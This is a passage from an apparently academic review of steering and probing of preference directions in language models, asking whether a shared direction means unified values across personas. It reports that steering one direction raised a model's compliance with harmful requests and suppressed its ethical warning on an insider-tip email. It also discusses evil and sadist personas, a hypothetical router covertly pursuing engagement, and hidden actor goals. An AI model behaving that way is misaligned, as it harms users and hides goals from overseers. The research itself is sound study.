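Here μ is the difference between the average activations with and without the trait. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked. In simulated data, where the true direction was known, the ratio closely tracked how near the estimate came to it. Steering may therefore often fail because researchers estimate the direction badly. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, got similarly good predictions by applying the model's output weights to its intermediate activations.

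Steering can also appear to succeed while making the model's output worse. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for text produced by prompting for the same behaviour. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered a model at several points in its reasoning and changed more of its answers, but mainly for the worse.

The average is less of a concern for the preference vector's main result. When Gilg and colleagues pushed one task up and the other down, Gemma chose the task they had pushed up in about 99% of trials at full strength, so very few pairs can have moved the wrong way. Steering a single task had about half the effect, and an average of that size could hide many exceptions.

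### Controls for steering

Researchers should also compare a steering vector with other directions of the same size. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels. The real vector raised the score for flattery by 42.5 points, while the controls lowered it in eight of ten cases. Using a different control, Lu and colleagues found that steering along their axis changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana".

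Random directions are a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions they rarely line up with anything the model uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) also compared steering vectors with structured directions of equal length. Llama responded selectively to the vector for the task, but Qwen also responded to several of the structured directions. Directions of equal length may disturb the model by different amounts, so the main experiments in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* matched random directions by their impact on the model.

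Berg and Kaiser combined the answers about which zone to continue in with the reversed answers about which zone to avoid. On this combined measure, the valence direction ranked above all 24 random directions in all seven of their models. A direction with no special effect would rank first among 25 only one time in 25. This slightly strengthens the evidence for the two models without a robust effect on the original question, but in Qwen3-32B the result came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma-3-27B the effect shrank at the strongest doses.

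Steering can pass these controls and still change activations far more than anything that occurs naturally. Shih and colleagues gave models a task, such as translating English into Spanish, with either correct or shuffled examples. Steering on the shuffled prompts had 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in activations from the correct prompt at all the remaining layers. But the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between activations on the two prompts. Steering with vectors of the natural length had very little effect, as did copying the natural activation at one layer.

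Gilg and colleagues limited their pushes to 6% of the typical length of an activation. If Gemma's activations spread evenly over all 5,376 dimensions, a typical projection onto one direction would be about 1.4% of that length, so the strongest push would be more than four times the size of a typical projection. This is only a rough guide, because real activations do not spread evenly. Stating the push as a multiple of how much the projection naturally varies between tasks would be more informative.

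Choosing the layer and strength after seeing the test data can also make a result look better than it is. Tan and colleagues chose their layers on a separate tenth of the data. Gilg and colleagues also used a separate sample to choose the layer, but 38 of the 150 pairs in the main test included a task from that sample. Lu and colleagues used the widest range of strengths over which the model's support for the opinions changed steadily, so a steady change on the opinion task was guaranteed and only the results on other tasks are informative. Berg and Kaiser used the middle layer for every model, which prevents such selection but may miss the best layer. In Billa's demonstration on two small models, the middle layer had no effect, but the layer that Billa's method recommended had one. The use of the middle layer could also explain Gemma's weak response to the valence vector.

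Even swapping the two tasks' natural projections can give misleading results. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 for a task the model likes and −1 for a task it dislikes, but no later layer uses it. The second can affect the choice, but is 0 on ordinary prompts. The direction (1, 1)/√2 separates the tasks perfectly. If researchers copy the liked task's projection into the disliked task's activation, (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The choice may then change because the second number is now 1, even though neither task normally affects that number.

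In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues call such effects interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions by this definition, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues found came from how they trained and evaluated their directions. Researchers don't have to settle this dispute to make progress, because they can test each part of a direction separately. In the example, swapping only the first number would leave the choice unchanged.

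Shih and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited the internal representation of one state without changing the text. The models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% to 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after control edits of the same rank, and the result varied with the move. The effect of an edit that raises a task's value should likewise depend on the question. The model should pick the task when asked what it prefers, but not when asked what to avoid.

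A method that works on one model may fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Replications should also include characters created through training, because the Llama characters and the Qwen sadist behaved so differently.

### When a direction counts as a representation

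Philosophers have proposed more general standards for calling an internal state a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the state carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* shows how a model can carry information without using it in its reports. Just before the models reported on their state, a probe could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness with at least 98.2% accuracy, yet the models did not report the pain.

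The concept of misrepresentation is harder to apply to preferences than to facts. If a direction represents whether Paris is in France, the world determines whether it is right. But if a high projection is itself the model's preference for a task, there is nothing for it to be wrong about. A direction that represents what the current character likes can be wrong, for example when the projection is high for a task the character reliably turns down. Such errors matter most for a shared value concept, which has to represent other people's tastes correctly.

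*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards for belief. Three of these also apply easily to preference. A preference direction is accurate if it agrees with the model's choices, uniform if it works across topics, ways of asking and characters, and in use if it affects what the model chooses.

Coherence needs more adaptation to apply to preferences. For beliefs, it requires that a model not represent a statement and its negation as both probably true. For preferences, a good test would use options with logical connections. The projection for a coin toss between two gifts should fall between the projections for the gifts, and "the forest burns down" should be on the opposite side of neutral from "firefighters save the forest". Checking for cycles is the more obvious test, but it can't reveal incoherence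 here because the projection gives each option a single number, which can never produce a cycle. Nobody appears to have tested the preference vector with logically connected options.

A single direction should meet all these standards in the same model. Williams observes that three leading studies each emphasise a different aspect of valence: how models express it in language, how it relates to preferences, and its role in pursuing goals. Finding each aspect in a different direction and a different model does not show that any single direction has all three.

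### How the main directions score

The table applies the tests to five kinds of direction. A dash means that the main studies do not appear to report the test.

| Test | Preference vector | Valence-Assent Axis | Value Axis | Trait vectors | Hidden valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | – | Not needed, as no labels were used to fit it | – | Yes | – |
| Text-only baseline | Yes | – | – | – | Yes, identical text |
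| New topics or tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Baseline for similar preferences | Yes | – | – | – | Not needed, as the zones were meaningless |
| Reversed context | Partly, clearest in Gemma | – | Question only | – | Question only |
| Control directions of equal size | Yes | Neutral words instead | – | Yes | Yes |
| Separate choice of layer and strength | Partly | Partly | Layer only | – | Yes |
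| Other models | Probing yes, steering no | Eight models | Two models | Several models | Clear in five of seven |
| Characters set by training | Mixed | – | – | Partly | – |

Jiang and colleagues built an axis similar to the Value Axis in a second model, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and it also worked on new rules. The entry for trait vectors combines several studies, so no single vector has passed all of those tests. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their map of traits would hold in other models or after fine-tuning.

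A missing random-label control is a minor gap if a direction already works on unseen topics, but a missing reversal is a serious one because the direction may describe only what the Assistant happens to like. The preference vector has the best evidence of following a character's tastes. Its most serious gap is in replication, both of its steering results and of its transfer to trained characters. Hidden valence comes from the most tightly controlled experiment but has not been tested on a character with opposite tastes.

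## Whether a shared representation makes a model's values unified

Suppose the preference vector passed every one of these tests, on trained characters as well as prompted ones. It would be tempting to conclude that the model has one set of values underneath its many roles. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. One direction predicts and changes the model's choices in many contexts.
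2. In each of those contexts, the same valuation process produces the projection onto that direction.
3. A single valuation process tends to produce a single ranking.

If all three hold, the model should tend to rank options the same way in every context. Its values would still not be fully unified, because that also requires constant rates of exchange between goods.

The first premise has the best support, at least for Gemma under persona prompts. Support is weak elsewhere because steering barely moved Qwen's choices and probes did not transfer between the Assistant and a sadistic persona created by fine-tuning. The other two premises concern processing upstream of the direction, and most of the evidence about it is indirect.

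### Many valuations, one scoreboard

A language model could use a shared representation of preference without having unified values. It could compute a separate evaluation in each context and write the result along a common direction because later layers already read from there. Reading that direction would then reveal the model's preferences in every context, and intervening on it could change them, even if the evaluations were computed in entirely different ways.

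Let z be the projection for an option o. The two possibilities are

separate processes: z = v_c(o)

one process: z = V(o, t),

where v_c is a valuation that belongs to context c, and t stands for whatever the text implies about the current character's tastes. In any given set of contexts the two can agree exactly. Probing only reads z, and steering adds to z however the model arrived at it, so neither can tell them apart.

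Unfamiliar tastes are better evidence of whether a model uses one valuation process or many. A network is very unlikely to have learned a separate valuation in advance for every unusual taste, such as a fascination with TED talks on AI, but changing the one sentence of a biography that described this taste changed the projection of the matching task. For tastes that a prompt spells out, a single process that takes the description as an input seems more likely than separate valuations.

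Wholesale changes of character may work differently. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin describe persona vectors as "gateway features". On this hypothesis, the weights store many inferential paths, some of them contradictory, and the position along a persona vector determines which are active. The Assistant and the evil persona could then use different paths to evaluate things. But a footnote in the same paper suggests that personas largely share their circuitry, because a model of fixed capacity can represent more if it reuses circuits and reserves only a few directions for the differences between characters.

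Researchers could test whether the Assistant and the evil persona share one valuation by tracing which parts of the network write to the preference direction. They could rank Gemma's attention heads by how much each contributes to the projection under the Assistant, then disable the top few under both personas. If the evil persona's projections stayed accurate while the Assistant's did not, the two valuations would be at least partly separate.

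### One process, opposite rankings

The best evidence for the second premise also undermines the third. A process that takes the character's tastes as an input may well be a single process, but it will produce a different ranking for each character. Similarly, a single route planner ranks the motorway first for a driver in a hurry and excludes it for a cyclist.

The evil persona is the clearest case because the direction that Gilg and colleagues fitted to the Assistant's choices also works for this character, who prefers harm. The slacker's ranking, not the Assistant's, is the furthest from the evil persona's, with a correlation of −0.27.

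A defender of unified values could reply that the model has one aim, to portray its character well. Portraying a villain well means choosing harm, so the model's choices change because its beliefs about its role have changed. But this aim is compatible with any behaviour, so it is testable only if the model playing the character has preferences of its own that sometimes show.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish two kinds of actor in *The Persona Selection Model*. A faithful actor sets personal goals aside while in character, whereas an unfaithful one lets them influence the role and might, for example, have Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. Only the unfaithful actor would leave traces in what the characters choose. Gilg and colleagues looked for such traces and found no special pull towards the Assistant's preferences, but they could have missed an actor whose preferences were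 quite different from the Assistant's.

### Whose values?

Anyone who asks whether "the model's values" are unified assumes that the model is what has them. Under several positions in this debate, that assumption is false or unsettled, and these positions lead to different expectations about shared directions.

Beckmann and Butlin trace the simulator view to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. On this view, a model trained to predict text generates characters much as a physics engine generates moving bodies. To predict a character well, the model has to represent what that character likes, so one would expect a value concept that works for heroes and villains alike, with no shared ranking of preferences behind it. Gilg and colleagues cite the same essay for the "shoggoth" picture of one agent wearing many masks. But a commenter on the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*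 points out that janus wanted a word for something that role-plays "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

The persona selection model includes most of this, along with the claim that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, mostly using representations the model already had. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. If they are right, the Assistant should share a preference direction with characters from fiction, and much of that direction should exist before post-training. A probe's partial success on Gemma's base model is consistent with this but is not enough to confirm it.

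Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything besides the characters has goals. One of their intermediate possibilities is a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which character to play. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system would pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. A preference vector that tracks the current character's preferences would not capture this goal, so the one goal common to every context could lie outside the shared direction.

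Beckmann and Butlin find three serious candidates for what would have the mind, if anything does. The first is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation. The second is only the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. The third is the set of mechanisms that produces a given persona in any conversation with that model. If either of the last two is right, the Assistant and the evil persona would be two minds. Each could have unified values, and the preference direction would be a mechanism they share.

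They count representations that change with the persona, including the preference vector, as support for these persona-based views, and say that representations that stay the same across personas would undermine those views. The evil persona's reversed scores are therefore evidence for separate minds and against unified values, for the same reason. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a being whose life can go well or badly probably needs broadly consistent preferences, and that personas are therefore better candidates for welfare than models.

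*Where is the Mind?* also cites Butlin's chapter on desire in artificial intelligence, among works that attribute mental states to language models because some of their internal representations play the right functional role. A preference direction might play the role of desire for one persona at a time, so attributing desires on this basis would not tell us whether the personas want the same things.

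A fair test of whether a model's values are unified should compare separate conversations, which share only the weights. Within one conversation, choices may be consistent partly because of activations stored from earlier in that conversation. A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin found that stored activations can sustain a persona. They had Qwen 3 32B process a conversation in which the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious, then shifted the KV cache entries for the model's own past replies about 15% along the Assistant axis. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the persona must persist partly through the stored activations.

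### What could bring separate values together

The third premise is only that one process *tends* towards one ranking. Even if today's models do not have a single ranking, training might push them towards one.

On the face of it, shard theory gives little reason to expect unified values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward centre activates and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Preferences formed this way ought to vary with the situation.

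Separate influences could still share a direction. If two of them bear on the same decision, the network has to weigh them against each other somewhere, and a common direction would be a convenient place to do so. A shared direction is therefore not evidence against shard theory, but finding that a model trades values off at the same rates across very different contexts would be.

Shard theory may also exaggerate how closely values are tied to particular situations. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience and objects that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less situation-specific. A written constitution used in training might have a similar effect on a language model, because it describes the character in general terms before any particular situation arises.

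*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes one way shards can merge. An agent systematizes its values when it starts to represent them as special cases of a simpler, broader value. For example, a person who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful. In shard terms, the shards negotiate and form a coalition in which some have almost no power.

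Systematization has to balance simplicity against conservatism, the agent's tendency to preserve its existing values. An opposite process, value concretization, can narrow values. For example, a model that has the goal of acquiring resources in general, but is trained only where money is available, may end up with the goal of acquiring just money.

If systematization happens in language models, one direction should gradually replace several, and the model should also choose differently in cases where its old values conflict, as the former believer in honesty does. If only the directions change, the model may have acquired a convenient summary of values it still holds separately.

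A reader of Ngo's post defends roughly that alternative, arguing that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to start valuing some W that generates them, though it might use W as a shortcut. Someone who likes Alice and Bob may plan for the good of "people" when thinking about the economy and still care only about Alice and Bob. Ngo replies that separate values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, and that a capable mind would notice this and repair it. On both accounts, a general value representation should appear. They differ on which representation determines the agent's choice when helping people in general would hurt Alice and Bob. Researchers could test this by steering or removing each representation in such cases.

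A model's values could also become unified without any merging. Beckmann and Butlin note that post-training tries to make every persona except the Assistant harder to reach. If it succeeded completely, only the Assistant would remain, and its ranking would be the model's only one.

### A common place for training to act

Even if a shared direction does not amount to unified values, it could make them easier to create. Suppose each context computes its own valuation and writes it to the common direction, and training then adds one further contribution that does not depend on the context:

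z = v_c(o) + u(o).

Suppose a pirate persona values theft at 3 and honest trade at 1, while the Assistant values theft at 1 and honest trade at 3. If training adds 4 to the value of honest trade in every context, trade rises to 5 for the pirate and 7 for the Assistant, and both now choose it over theft. The gaps between trade and theft, 2 for the pirate and 6 for the Assistant, still differ, so the rates of exchange are not yet the same. But the larger the amount added by training is relative to the old valuations, the more alike the rankings will be. Without a common direction, training would have to make the same change separately for each persona.

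Some changes along the direction would not have this effect. Beckmann and Butlin point out that light fine-tuning can amount to adding a fixed vector to the activations at every token. If that vector lay along the preference direction, it would raise both options equally and leave the comparison between them unchanged. It could matter more when the model must decide whether to accept a single request.

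Gilg and colleagues' steering results fit this distinction. When they pushed Gemma up the preference direction at every token, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. When they pushed it down, compliance fell from 100% to 70% on benign requests and to 35% on sensitive ones.

Steering on particular words had more specific effects. In one long prompt, a finance chief asks for help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering on the words about the tip suppressed the model's usual ethical warning. The researchers also wrote matching prompts with no ethical problem. Steering negatively on the corresponding words made the model raise an ethical concern in 49% of trials, compared with 2% when they steered on a neutral passage of similar length. The same direction therefore affects choices, refusals and warnings, so a change in training that acted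 on it could affect many behaviors.

It is less clear whether training acts on the shared representation. Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, but the persona selection model explains this without a common preference direction. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on an answer strengthens whichever characters would have given it. They cite inoculation prompting as evidence. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The model learns the same programming habits in both cases, but the request changes what the code implies about the character who wrote it.

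These explanations predict different results for characters that were not part of the training. Researchers could train the Assistant to like a harmless topic it had been indifferent to, then measure the evil persona's tastes. The evil persona should also like the topic more if training added a common term, but its tastes should stay much the same if training only changed which character the Assistant is.

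Marks and colleagues report one sign that the Assistant's preferences influence the model even when it isn't writing as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user says that a coin flip will decide the model's task. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The model still favored the preferred task across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, whereas the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

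Post-training had therefore made the model predict outcomes that suit the Assistant, even when the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations: the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. The common term u would produce something close to this last effect. But the same models avoid continuing very harmful text outside any conversation, so some of the effect may be a specific aversion to harm. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks that the model ranks far apart would show how much of the ranking carries over when the Assistant is not speaking.

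### Small models and large ones

Sharing might also be a side effect of limited capacity, if smaller models have to compress their personas' preferences into a common space. Gilg and colleagues raise this possibility because both of their negative results came from the larger Qwen. If they are right, shared representations would become a weaker route to unified values as models grow.

Giving each of seven personas its own direction would use only seven of the 5,376 dimensions in Gemma's activations. Computing the evaluations takes more capacity, because the network has to recognise thousands of kinds of task and work out how much each one appeals to the character. If compression encourages sharing, it probably does so mainly by encouraging a common valuation process, so the hypothesis is most relevant to the second premise.

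Qwen is also an imperfect example of a large model. It is a mixture of experts that uses only about 10 billion parameters per token (the "A10B" in its full name), compared with Gemma's 27 billion. It can store more than Gemma but computes less per token, so it is hard to say which model is under more pressure to reuse circuits. The successful transfer to trained characters in Llama, which has just 8 billion parameters, fits the compression hypothesis, but those characters were also trained differently.

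Ngo gives a similar reason to doubt that larger models will unify their values. Human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so AI systems may have less need to simplify their values than people do. Mazeika and colleagues found that choices become more coherent as models grow, but they mostly measured the default Assistant. A larger model could give each character a more coherent ranking even if the characters' valuations differ more from one another than they do in a smaller model.

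Berg and Kaiser's comparison of OLMo's training stages suggests that training can connect an existing representation to choice without creating a new one. The common route would require this, but they did not compare characters with different values.

Testing the compression hypothesis properly would require models of several sizes from one family, with the same architecture and training data. Researchers would fit a probe for each persona at each size and measure transfer above the baseline, the overlap between the circuits that write to the direction, and the similarity of the personas' rankings. Under the compression hypothesis, transfer and circuit overlap should fall as models grow. Repeating the measurements at successive checkpoints would help test for systematization, which predicts that the rankings should become more alike during training. The measurements need to stay separate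 because the personas' rankings could become more or less alike whether or not the model keeps a shared direction.
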